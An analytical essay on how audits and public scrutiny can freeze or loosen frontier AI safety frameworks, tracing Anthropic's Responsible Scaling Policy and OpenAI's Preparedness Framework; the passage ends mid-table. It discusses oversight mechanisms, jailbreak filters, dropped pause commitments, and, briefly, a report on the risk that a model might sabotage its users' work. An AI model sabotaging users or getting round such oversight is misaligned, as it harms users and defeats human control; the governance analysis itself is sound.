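# How audits can freeze AI safety procedures in place

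## Why a checked procedure is hard to change

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and how it responds when those risks appear. The first dates from September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had a framework by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and follow one.

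Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. For example, Anthropic's policy, as METR recorded it in March 2025, set one at the ability to significantly help people with a basic science background obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To check whether a model has reached a threshold, the developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could give serious help with a severe harm or carry one out. Some are sets of questions that biologists help write. Others are uplift trials, which measure how much further novices get with the model than without it. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) more closely against theft and restrict what users can do with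 it. Most frameworks also commit the developer to delaying release until those protections are in place.

An audit is an independent check of conduct against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. Statutory audits of frontier AI developers begin only in 2028, so for now outsiders do the checking by comparing each new version of a framework with the last. Both kinds of scrutiny can catch a developer that breaks its word. They may also produce ossification, in which people keep a procedure they know to be inferior because scrutiny makes it too difficult to change. The opposite danger is loosening, a revision that lowers the protection a procedure gives, whether or not the developer says so.

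### The ossification argument

To report that a developer did what it promised, an auditor needs a written procedure that names a test, states a threshold, and stayed the same throughout the period under review. Once the procedure is audited, outsiders judge staff by the same text that staff follow, so anyone who wants to change it has to explain the change to those outsiders.

Outsiders are badly placed to judge a developer's explanation for a change. Anthropic's threshold, in its March 2025 wording, compared what a would-be attacker could do with the model against what the same person could do with the online resources of 2023. Suppose a developer with a similar threshold moves the baseline to 2026. This is reasonable, because attackers can now use newer resources and the old comparison overstates what the model adds. But the newer baseline also makes the threshold harder to reach, because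 the attacker without the model now starts with more help. An outsider who sees only the edit cannot tell whether the developer has corrected a measurement or made its own threshold easier to stay under, when in fact it has done both.

The developer bears the burden of that doubt. Its staff write the justification, and its name appears in the critical coverage or, later, in the auditor's findings. A better test somewhat lowers the chance of disaster, but this mostly benefits people outside the company, including competitors who can copy the test for free. Leaving the old baseline in place does the developer no visible harm. So the old procedure stays without anyone acting in bad faith, even where the people who run it know a better one.

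Being hard to change matters more when a procedure goes out of date quickly, as procedures do in AI. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that a standard written today will probably fall short within a year. They give the example of ChatGPT, which within months gained a new underlying model, then the ability to take in images, and then the ability to make them. A standard that fitted the product at its release would have missed most of what it could do by the end of 2023. They also note that people assumed text-only models could not carry out multi-step projects until early 2023, when outside programmers released AutoGPT, which did so by chaining instances of a model together. They propose a standing board that keeps rewriting the audit standards. This would move the job of revising away from the developer, but the board would still have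 to persuade the same sceptical readers.

Developers do change their safety frameworks, so the argument fails if it means that nothing ever changes. METR found a clause on future updates in all twelve frameworks, whereas only nine contained capability thresholds. Developers also use these clauses. Between METR's March and December 2025 editions, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers its framework covers, and xAI replaced a draft with a finished document. The question is why developers make some changes and not others.

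### The developer's decision

Let B be the safety gain from a revision, as the developer values it. Let J be the cost of justifying the revision, p the chance that outsiders read it as a weakening, and L the cost to the developer of that reading. The developer revises only if

B > J + p × L

A developer wants to replace an ageing biology test with a better one. In invented numbers, measured in weeks of senior staff time, the developer values the gain at 10. Justifying the swap (J) would take 4, and a hostile reading, which has a probability (p) of 0.3, would use up 30. The right-hand side of the inequality is 4 + 0.3 × 30 = 13, which is more than 10, so the developer keeps the old test. If nobody were watching, J might be 1 and p might be 0.05. The right-hand side would then be 2.5, and the developer would make the swap at once. The gain to the world at large might be 100, but the inequality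 includes only the gain to the developer.

More paperwork can sometimes help a change go ahead. Suppose the developer spends another 2 weeks on a bridge study, raising J to 6. The study runs the old and new tests on the same models so that readers can translate one set of results into the other. If it convinces enough people to lower p to 0.1, the total drops to 9 and the swap goes ahead. A requirement to justify changes does the most harm when the justification takes a lot of work and persuades nobody.

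The inequality also suggests that a framework ossified by scrutiny would grow more easily than it shrinks. Adding a danger to the list, as Google DeepMind did, carries almost no risk of a hostile reading, while deleting an obsolete test carries a good deal, even when the deletion is harmless. Developers also have a reason to save changes up, since much of J is the same for a small change as for a large one. If a change must be worth more than 13 to go ahead, three improvements worth 5 each would all fail alone, but would pass together if the threshold for the bundle stays at 13. Readers would then find it harder to spot a weakening in the resulting rewrite.

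A developer may also want a revision for reasons other than safety, for example because an easier threshold would let it release a model sooner. If that commercial gain is 50, used in place of B, and outsiders recognize the change as a weakening nine times in ten, the cost is 4 + 27 = 31 and the developer still goes ahead. With these numbers, scrutiny deters the developer from making a modest improvement but not from weakening the procedure for a large commercial gain.

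### An audit as a filter

From outside the company, an audit looks like a filter on proposed revisions. In this example, whose numbers are again invented, a developer's staff propose 20 changes to its framework over some years. Twelve would improve the framework and 8 would weaken it. Each improvement that gets through scores +1. A weakening might do as much harm as an improvement does good, or twice as much, so the table gives scores for both cases.

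| What the audit does | Improvements adopted | Weakenings adopted | Net, weakening = −1 | Net, weakening = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 12 | 8 | +4 | −4 |
| Blocks three in four of everything | 3 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Blocks mostly weakenings | 10 | 2 | +8 | +6 |
| Blocks mostly improvements | 3 | 5 | −2 | −7 |

If an audit blocks three in four improvements and three in four weakenings, 60 percent of the changes that get through are still improvements, the same share as before. This audit is worse than no audit if a weakening does as much harm as an improvement does good, and better if a weakening does twice that much harm. People who worry about ossification and people who worry about loosening can therefore agree on what the audit blocks and still disagree about whether to have it. An audit that can tell improvements from weakenings does better under both weightings. The bottom row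 shows what the developer's inequality would produce if weakenings tended to have more money behind them.

The number of revisions is a poor guide to how good a framework becomes. The developer in the bottom row adopts eight changes but ends up with a worse framework than the developer that adopts five under an auditor who blocks indiscriminately. This limits what we can learn from the best statistical work on ossification, which consists largely of counting.

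### Where the word comes from

That work concerns American federal agencies, which write most of their important regulations through notice and comment. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites public comment, and then issues a final rule with an explanation. McGarity (1992) argued in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* that extra procedures, required analyses and outside reviews had made this process so burdensome that agencies had begun to look for ways around it.

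The Cato Institute's *Embracing Ossification* credits McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, with coining the term "ossification." McGarity credited E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency, who had used the word at a Duke University symposium in 1990. Elliott told Yackee and Yackee, for their 2012 paper *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, that he thought the medical metaphor probably came from his then wife, who was in medical school.

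McGarity mostly blamed the courts. From the early 1970s federal judges developed "hard look review," which required an agency to explain its decisions in detail, consider alternatives, and give strong reasons for departing from any earlier decision. A developer who revises a framework faces a burden close to that last requirement. McGarity expected that agencies would fail to regulate, regulate late, abandon proposals halfway, or regulate by improper means. In a passage that Yackee and Yackee quote, Richard Pierce, another law professor, argued that an agency will not write many rules if it expects each one to take five to ten years and tens of thousands of staff hours, with an even chance that a court will then strike it down. This reasoning is close to the inequality.

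The evidence came largely from case studies. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst studied the federal car safety agency, which lost six of twelve court cases over its rules but only one over a recall. The agency gradually shifted from setting standards in advance to recalling cars after the fact, because judges had made recalls easier to defend, whether or not they prevented crashes better.

### Counting the rules

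Yackee and Yackee doubted that such cases were typical. They collected all 2,718 final notice-and-comment rules that the Department of the Interior issued from 1950 to 1990, and compared the years up to 1975 with the years after, when, according to the thesis, ossification had set in. They chose Interior because its main agencies existed throughout the period, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency dates only from 1970.

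Yackee and Yackee found little evidence of ossification on three of their four tests. The number of rules issued each year rose by more than half. The share of proposals that became final rules barely moved, from nearly 89 percent to nearly 88. The department did not turn to press releases, internal orders or rules without comment as substitutes. The fourth test did show more delay. Before 1976, about 90 percent of proposals that became rules did so within a year. Afterwards about 65 percent did, so the share that took longer more than tripled. Even so, about nine in ten were finished within two years, and only seventeen rules took five years or more, the time McGarity had suggested for an average rule. Yackee and Yackee called the evidence for ossification "mixed and relatively weak".

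They also thought the extra time had brought some benefit. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014. One rule from 1959 had covered public comments in a single sentence that didn't state whether there had been any. None of the eleven Interior regulators they interviewed saw informal policy as a replacement for the full procedure, largely because courts defer more to rules that have been through it. Scrutiny can therefore benefit the reviser, which the simple inequality leaves out.

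Other studies had similar findings. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural constraints may even speed rules up, though the effect may fade or reverse as a proposal ages. *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) cites an earlier analysis of 150 environmental rules, which found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took. William Jordan examined 61 cases in which a federal appeals court sent a rule back, and the agency saved at least part of its policy in all but five. If that is typical, agencies that feared the courts were overestimating L. The most recent study, *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025), surveyed 1,460 heads of state agencies and again found that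 agencies were issuing plenty of rules.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the Interior study had tested the wrong claim. It measured time only from the published proposal, when much of the work was already done. In a study of ninety air-pollution rules, Wendy Wagner and two co-authors had found an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half after it. Pierce applied that ratio to Interior and concluded that most of its rules had taken six to eight years. The omission is serious, but his estimate is hard to accept, because he also maintains that routine rules go through quickly with modest effort, and most of Interior's rules were presumably routine. Pierce also objected to using 1976 as the dividing line, arguing that courts had been slowing agencies down since the 1960s and that Supreme Court decisions in 1973 and 1978 had partly freed them.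 If so, rules should have moved faster after 1976, but they moved more slowly.

His best point was that ossification affects the hundred or so rules a year that are controversial and have large economic stakes, and that an average over thousands of minor rules will hide it. He admitted that proponents of the ossification thesis, himself included, had often stated it too broadly, and that nobody had systematically measured how long the big rules take. The Interior data give him some support. From 1974, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished virtually all its ordinary rules within a year, but slightly under 60 percent of its endangered species rules. Those rules are often contentious, but they are also scientifically harder, which would slow them even without judicial review.

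Safety frameworks look more like Pierce's hundred rules than like Interior's 2,718, because each has only a handful of thresholds and changes to them are rarely routine. A developer is freer than any agency to make such changes, since no court reviews a revision to a voluntary framework and the company can publish a new version whenever it likes. Yackee and Yackee acknowledged that they could not count the rules that officials thought of but never proposed. Abandoned changes are even harder to count for AI, because an agency that drops a proposal at least leaves a notice in the Federal Register, while a developer that decides against a revision usually leaves no public record.

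## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a partial exception. It published eight versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and May 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the largest rewrite, has described how long he spent trying to change the policy and why. Anthropic also keeps a public log that briefly explains each version (Anthropic, 2026). The scrutiny came from readers of the published text, the company's own staff and, late in 2026, outside reviewers whom Anthropic invited, rather than from a statutory audit.

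### The original design

Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. Version 1.0 consisted mainly of if-then commitments, which tied each capability threshold to a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic spelled out ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about what such models could do. Many readers took the policy to mean that if a model reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training or releasing models until the safeguards were ready.

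When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said it had hoped this design would lead staff to treat safeguards as launch requirements and build them faster, and lead competitors to adopt similar policies. It had expected that each time a model crossed a threshold, the company would have evidence it could use to persuade governments and other developers to act. It had also hoped that governments would be helping by the time models reached the highest levels, where no company could manage the safeguards alone.

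Anthropic had also always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. METR's 2023 outline for such policies had proposed stricter conditions for an exception. A developer could continue scaling if it thought the risk from its rivals was unacceptably high and had tried everything else, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

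### The lapses of the first year

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the policy and published four shortfalls alongside version 2.0 in October 2024. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy but had not amended the policy. Some tests had left out basic elicitation, the techniques for drawing out everything a model can do, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned for a sixfold increase in scale, because they had no technique for predicting such a margin with confidence. Anthropic judged that all four had posed minimal risk. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track its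 own compliance better.

The autonomy tests come closest to the ossification argument, but the staff did not behave as it predicts. The policy's benchmark was tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and the staff immediately replaced the placeholder tasks with what they considered a better measure of it. Anthropic later acknowledged this as a shortfall because, on one reading of an ambiguous clause, the staff should also have changed the policy. A formal auditor could record the same substitution as non-compliance, and the next team might then keep the placeholder tasks.

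After its evaluations ran three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between them from three months to six. Testers had overrun because they were improving their elicitation, and the extension was meant to prevent rushed work. A two-week grace period would have covered the overrun. The longer interval may well produce better tests, but it also loosens the policy by doubling the time that can pass between them. The gaps in elicitation should worry an outsider more than the lateness, since a test that fails to draw out an ability makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic responded to those gaps by starting to track them systematically.

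### Two edits in spring 2025

Anthropic mostly added to the policy in version 2.1, in March 2025. It introduced a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It split its threshold for AI research and development in two, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically accelerating the scaling of AI. It also promised to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards. One would expect this pattern if adding to a framework under scrutiny is easier than removing from it.

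Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which concerned the theft of model weights, in version 2.2 of the policy, effective on 14 May 2025. Until then, the company had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government, willingly or not. The new version amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards later that month.

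Anthropic called the revision minor, but it loosened the standard, which now covered fewer kinds of thief. Karnofsky's account suggests a reason other than convenience, namely that people had disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should stop even a technically skilled employee with authorized access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others meant a lower standard, which he thought Anthropic probably met even without the limits on outgoing data that had absorbed much of its effort. The footnote settled the disagreement in favour of the lower standard, within weeks of the deadline for meeting it.

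This is awkward for the claim that scrutiny freezes frameworks. Anthropic had a deadline, a footnote took little explaining, and the weakening went through.

### The year before version 3.0

Karnofsky had been pressing for a much larger revision since February 2025. Anthropic published the result, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, and he wished it had come a lot sooner. When people asked what a commitment was worth if the company could revise it at any time, he replied that his experience had been nothing like that.

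He had thought of the first policy as a draft that Anthropic would keep improving, but he found that many people considered any loosening of its commitments dishonourable, whatever the merits of the change. He said he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version had he known. If other developers draw the same lesson, scrutiny of revisions will lead them to write weaker frameworks from the start, and outsiders will have no earlier version to compare them with.

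Karnofsky also thought the old policy put pressure on Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If the company found that a model had crossed either of two thresholds, CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, people generally understood that it would have to protect the model's weights against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leadership thought it reasonably likely that models would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Such a finding could do the company extreme damage and, he believed, bring the public little benefit. He felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he did not want the people making these decisions to work under that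 pressure.

Karnofsky also complained about priorities. To meet the ASL-3 standard, staff focused on a few measures against theft of the weights, especially limits on how much data could leave the company's systems. He thought this was a fairly good bet, but worried that it had drawn effort away from duller work that would have protected against many more kinds of attack. Preparing for ASL-4 was worse, because the goals were so far out of reach that staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope they would not have to meet the requirements soon.

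This account comes from the person who wanted the change, and he published it the day the change was made. It closely fits the ossification argument, since he describes people spending a year following a policy that he, at least, believed was distorting their work. But the timing only partly supports him. Anthropic issued versions 2.1 and 2.2 during that year, so scrutiny had not frozen the policy as a whole, and a rewrite of this size would have taken months even without scrutiny.

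The changes accumulated in the meantime and were released together, as one would expect from the developer's inequality. Anthropic's log includes a marked-up comparison with the previous text for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, which changed the most. A marked-up copy of such a comprehensive rewrite might not have helped readers much, however, and Karnofsky did point out the largest weakening himself.

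He wanted scrutiny to continue, and he wanted it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons. But he also wanted people to judge each revision on its merits rather than object to it simply because it was a change. In terms of the filter described earlier, he wanted an audience that blocks mostly weakenings and complained that his audience resisted every change.

### What scrutiny improved

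Karnofsky also gave some of the best evidence that a published commitment can make a company safer. He believed that researchers had prioritised Anthropic's classifiers largely because the policy required resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. The classifiers, Anthropic's main defence against jailbreaks, are separate filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block help with chemical and biological weapons.

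The research was only part of the work. Engineers had to build the filters into the production systems and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decide on requests for exemptions, and make sure that partner companies serving the models followed the same rules. Most of these people had other priorities, and some had their own views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky, who argued that the policy had worked here, thought the defences would have ended up weaker without a declared goal that everyone knew the leadership supported. But he was unsure whether the defences had been worth all the effort.

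In May 2025 Anthropic wrote a safeguards report to explain to its board and the public why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Afterwards, when staff considered exempting a customer from the filters or changing how the filters worked, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the report's next update. Karnofsky liked this because it discouraged people from adding risk but didn't forbid any particular decision.

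This is J in the inequality, the burden of justifying a change, and it was useful here. A single exemption is worth little to the company, so having to write a paragraph about it may be enough to stop the exemptions that nobody can defend. Much more was at stake with CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, where a finding might have halted the company for years, so everyone involved had a reason to avoid making one.

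### The duty to pause

Anthropic made two independent changes in version 3.0. It removed the implied duty to pause when safeguards fell short. It also stopped specifying in advance which safeguards each higher level of ability would require, and began publishing Risk Reports in which it argues for its assessment of how dangerous its models are.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the overhaul. It had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had shifted their focus from safety to competitiveness and growth. And a single company might be unable to put the safeguards for the highest levels in place. The research institute RAND had concluded that its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable states, was "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made compliance easy, but that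 this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Karnofsky went further and argued that pausing unilaterally would usually be a mistake. Some competitors not far behind would treat a pause as an opportunity. A pause would also raise little alarm, because a developer can lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before it can show that they are dangerous. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 when it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought that a company that stopped work in that position would look alarmist, and that people would take the next warning less seriously.

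Critics, however, complained that Anthropic had broken promises that others had relied on. The company's own statements show how much they had relied on them. Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months, and that the principles behind such policies helped inform early AI law. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because they knew Anthropic for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have read the policy as a promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One forum critic replied that the broken commitments had been predictable, and was sadder that Karnofsky, like Amodei, seemed to be shirking responsibility over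 government regulation.

Anthropic could instead have kept the duty and used the exit when needed. Karnofsky didn't think this was obviously wrong, but he disliked the idea of running two incompatible plans at once, with staff unsure which goals to work towards. He also expected that nobody would react when the company used the exit, and that other developers would conclude they could drop commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. This is the weakest part of his case, because an exit of the kind METR had proposed would at least have forced a developer to state publicly that its work was no longer safe. Version 3.0 has a milder requirement. A company that goes ahead with a high-risk model must describe in a Risk Report how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

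Removing the duty to pause loosened the policy. It did not repair an ossified procedure, since nobody was proposing a better way to pause. The dispute was about how much protection Anthropic should promise. Whether people lost any protection depends on whether the company would have kept its word, and it dropped the duty before a finding at the highest thresholds could test this. Karnofsky believed that no frontier developer would slow down significantly because of such a policy, which would mean the duty never protected anyone. But Anthropic built its jailbreak defences while the duty was in force, so the threat of a pause may have helped. Karnofsky attributed their success mostly to a shared public goal, and there is no comparable case without that threat to check his explanation against.

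### From lists of safeguards to argued reports

The case for replacing the lists is much better. Anthropic's models could pass most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet a pass did not show that the risk was high. A rule that depends on whether a model has crossed a threshold works badly when nobody can tell. Anthropic had already begun to work around this problem under the old policy. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating entry-level research. In the same log entry, it admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work, although the policy did not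 require one.

Readers also lost less than it might seem, because Anthropic had never filled in most of the lists for ASL-4 and above. The ASL-3 protections stayed in place. The change looks like a repair to a procedure that no longer produced usable results.

Outsiders find a report harder to check than a list of safeguards, because they have to judge an argument, often without the data behind it, rather than ask whether the company has put each safeguard in place. Karnofsky acknowledged that nothing in the new policy forces a company to write a good report. He hoped that people would compare developers' reports and shame the worst into improving. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, welcomed the reports because they often reveal things that are embarrassing or alarming for the companies. But he could not see how to write a reporting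 requirement that would be difficult for a determined company to game.

Mowshowitz also pointed out that Anthropic had written a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy California's Senate Bill 53, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He said the company had shown it would produce one submission for the law and another "for real". Such an arrangement would keep a working policy from ossifying, since the company could continue to revise it while the legal text stayed the same. But an auditor who checked only the legal text might learn little about how the company makes its decisions.

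The argument for Risk Reports is partly an argument against the duty to pause. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could have published the reports under the old policy, but that the people writing them would have been under constant pressure to show either that models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards were good enough. He expected the reports to be more honest with no penalty attached. He may be right, but the change also means that an honest finding of high risk no longer obliges anyone to stop.

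### Why outside review came late

Version 3.0 also introduced external review, in which independent experts would read a Risk Report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. Anthropic required this only for models far more capable than those it had at the time. Karnofsky explained that a reviewer would see highly sensitive information and could criticize the company with great authority. If the criticism was unreasonable, Anthropic could hardly answer it without disclosing secrets. The company had also barely tried such reviews, beyond a partial pilot covering one of its four categories of risk.

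Finding impartial reviewers was another difficulty. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community, and employees' donations could become a major source of income for the non-profits best qualified to do the work. Government agencies were unlikely to want to comment publicly on one company's practices. Karnofsky argued that a requirement that took effect later would push the company to gain experience now and show potential reviewers that there would be demand. He admitted that the threshold was somewhat higher than ideal, partly because the drafters had run out of time to refine it.

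The developer's worry about unreasonable criticism extends the ossification argument to the review itself, because a company that fears a hostile review will put off accepting one. Anthropic, however, acted before the review requirement applied. In version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, it authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose the company's directors, to request reviews and approve the reviewers. Later that year it gave METR access to internal data and staff.

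### Revisions after version 3.0

Anthropic issued three updates in the three months after version 3.0, as many as in the 29 months between versions 1.0 and 3.0. In version 3.1, it stated that it remained free to pause development even when the policy did not require it. It also clarified that its threshold for AI research meant AI doubling the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve, not doubling the productivity of researchers, as some readers had thought. Anthropic said that this did not significantly alter the policy, but the threshold is harder to reach under Anthropic's reading. Progress depends on computing power as well as on people, so researchers could become twice as productive without AI improving twice as fast.

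In May, in version 3.3 of the policy, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". That phrase doesn't show whether the new threshold was easier or harder to reach, but Anthropic also published the marked-up text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, has a section on policy changes since the previous report, with separate entries for both thresholds and for the rules on redaction. If the company continues this practice, readers will have a regular place to look for weakenings, which they did not have in 2025.

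The other new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals that do not bind the company. Karnofsky had concluded that staff work best towards goals that are ambitious but achievable. He thought embarrassment and poor performance reviews would be a strong enough incentive, though weaker than a halt to training. The two goals Anthropic had met by April 2026 differed in difficulty. One required it to finish an internal report, and the other only to start a set of ambitious security projects.

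In February, Anthropic set a more demanding goal on jailbreaks: to build an internal method that would find at least as much as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared against bounties run between April and September. The comparison measured the system against the work of people outside the company, although Anthropic did the grading.

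### A threshold met in November 2026

The clearest test of Karnofsky's prediction about honesty came in the autumn and concerned the threshold for AI research. The August Risk Report covered models as of mid-July. On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz summarizes METR's accompanying investigation, which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought that, on her reading of the policy, the company had already crossed the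 threshold.

Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the announcement from an amended prospectus for the company's stock market listing. Anthropic based the finding on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the documentation for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

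This fits Karnofsky's expectation that a company will admit more when admissions do it less harm. The nearest equivalent in the old policy was AI R&D-5, one of the two thresholds he had said would be very damaging to declare. But two other things could also explain the announcement: METR had just published its own view, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to investors who could sue if it understated a risk.

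Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Outsiders could read METR's conclusion but not all of the reasoning behind it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His statement is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

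### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back the general release of new advanced models. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the hold applied to some frontier models and would last until the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reached a higher standard. Anthropic had separately postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research into more capable ones. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

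Nine months after dropping the implied duty to pause, Anthropic was holding models back because it wanted better safeguards. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's claim that removing the duty did not mean going ahead regardless of risk. It also counts against the simplest version of the critics' fear, which is that a company will always continue if it is free to. Amodei called the delays costly and, according to Mathur, considers six weeks substantial when leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

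The delay is weaker evidence that the old pledge was unnecessary. The pledge was meant for a developer that had strong reasons not to stop and faced a halt that might last for years. Anthropic chose this delay itself, at a length it could manage, and in the same essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Investors did not treat the news as a serious cost either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares jumped while Anthropic faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community. The blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, put the rise at about 7 percent, but noted that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the announcement.

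Tech Trenches also objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date or would see the new one. Anthropic alone would decide when its safeguards were good enough to resume. The company had already disclosed the delay to investors in October, and it had released new versions of its Mythos and Fable models on 9 November. The blogger accepted that something had changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. On this point, securities law gave outsiders better assurance than the safety framework did.

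A duty written down in advance would have let outsiders check whether Anthropic stopped when it should have and resumed only after meeting a stated condition. The November announcement gives them a target date for training and a general standard for releases. Business Today reports that Anthropic may extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Outsiders would learn more from an extension than from the original six-week delay, because Anthropic would have to lose more ground to competitors to meet its own standard.

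## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has revised its Preparedness Framework far less often than Anthropic has revised its own. It published a beta version in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025, and in August 2026 it announced that it would revise the framework again. The April 2025 revision is a good test of how much outside readers can catch without a formal audit, because both versions are public and OpenAI included a list of changes with the second.

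### The first version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four risk categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion, and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy or improve itself. OpenAI would score each risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if every risk scored Medium or below with safeguards, and could develop it further only if every risk scored High or below with safeguards.

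The testing rules were demanding. OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned (trained further) for each kind of misuse, to see the worst an attacker could get out of them. It would repeat the tests whenever effective compute (the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better methods) more than doubled. A Preparedness team would report to the company's leadership and board every month. Independent third parties would audit the results by reproducing them or reviewing the methods, but the framework set no schedule for these audits.

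OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and said it would keep refining them. A team that wanted to change the framework had to draft the new wording and summarize the evidence for and against it.

### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a log of twelve key changes. The table compares the main clauses and shows which changes appear in that log.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | In OpenAI's log? | Effect on protection |
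|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked category | Outside the framework | Yes | Lower |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Tracked category | Research category | Yes | Lower |
| Self-replication | Part of a tracked category | Research category | Yes | Lower |
| Condition for release | Score of Medium or below with safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Yes | Mixed |
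| Dangerous releases by rivals | No clause | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions | Yes | Lower if OpenAI uses it |
| Fine-tuned versions | Tests for each kind of misuse | Tests that depend on expected access | No | Lower |
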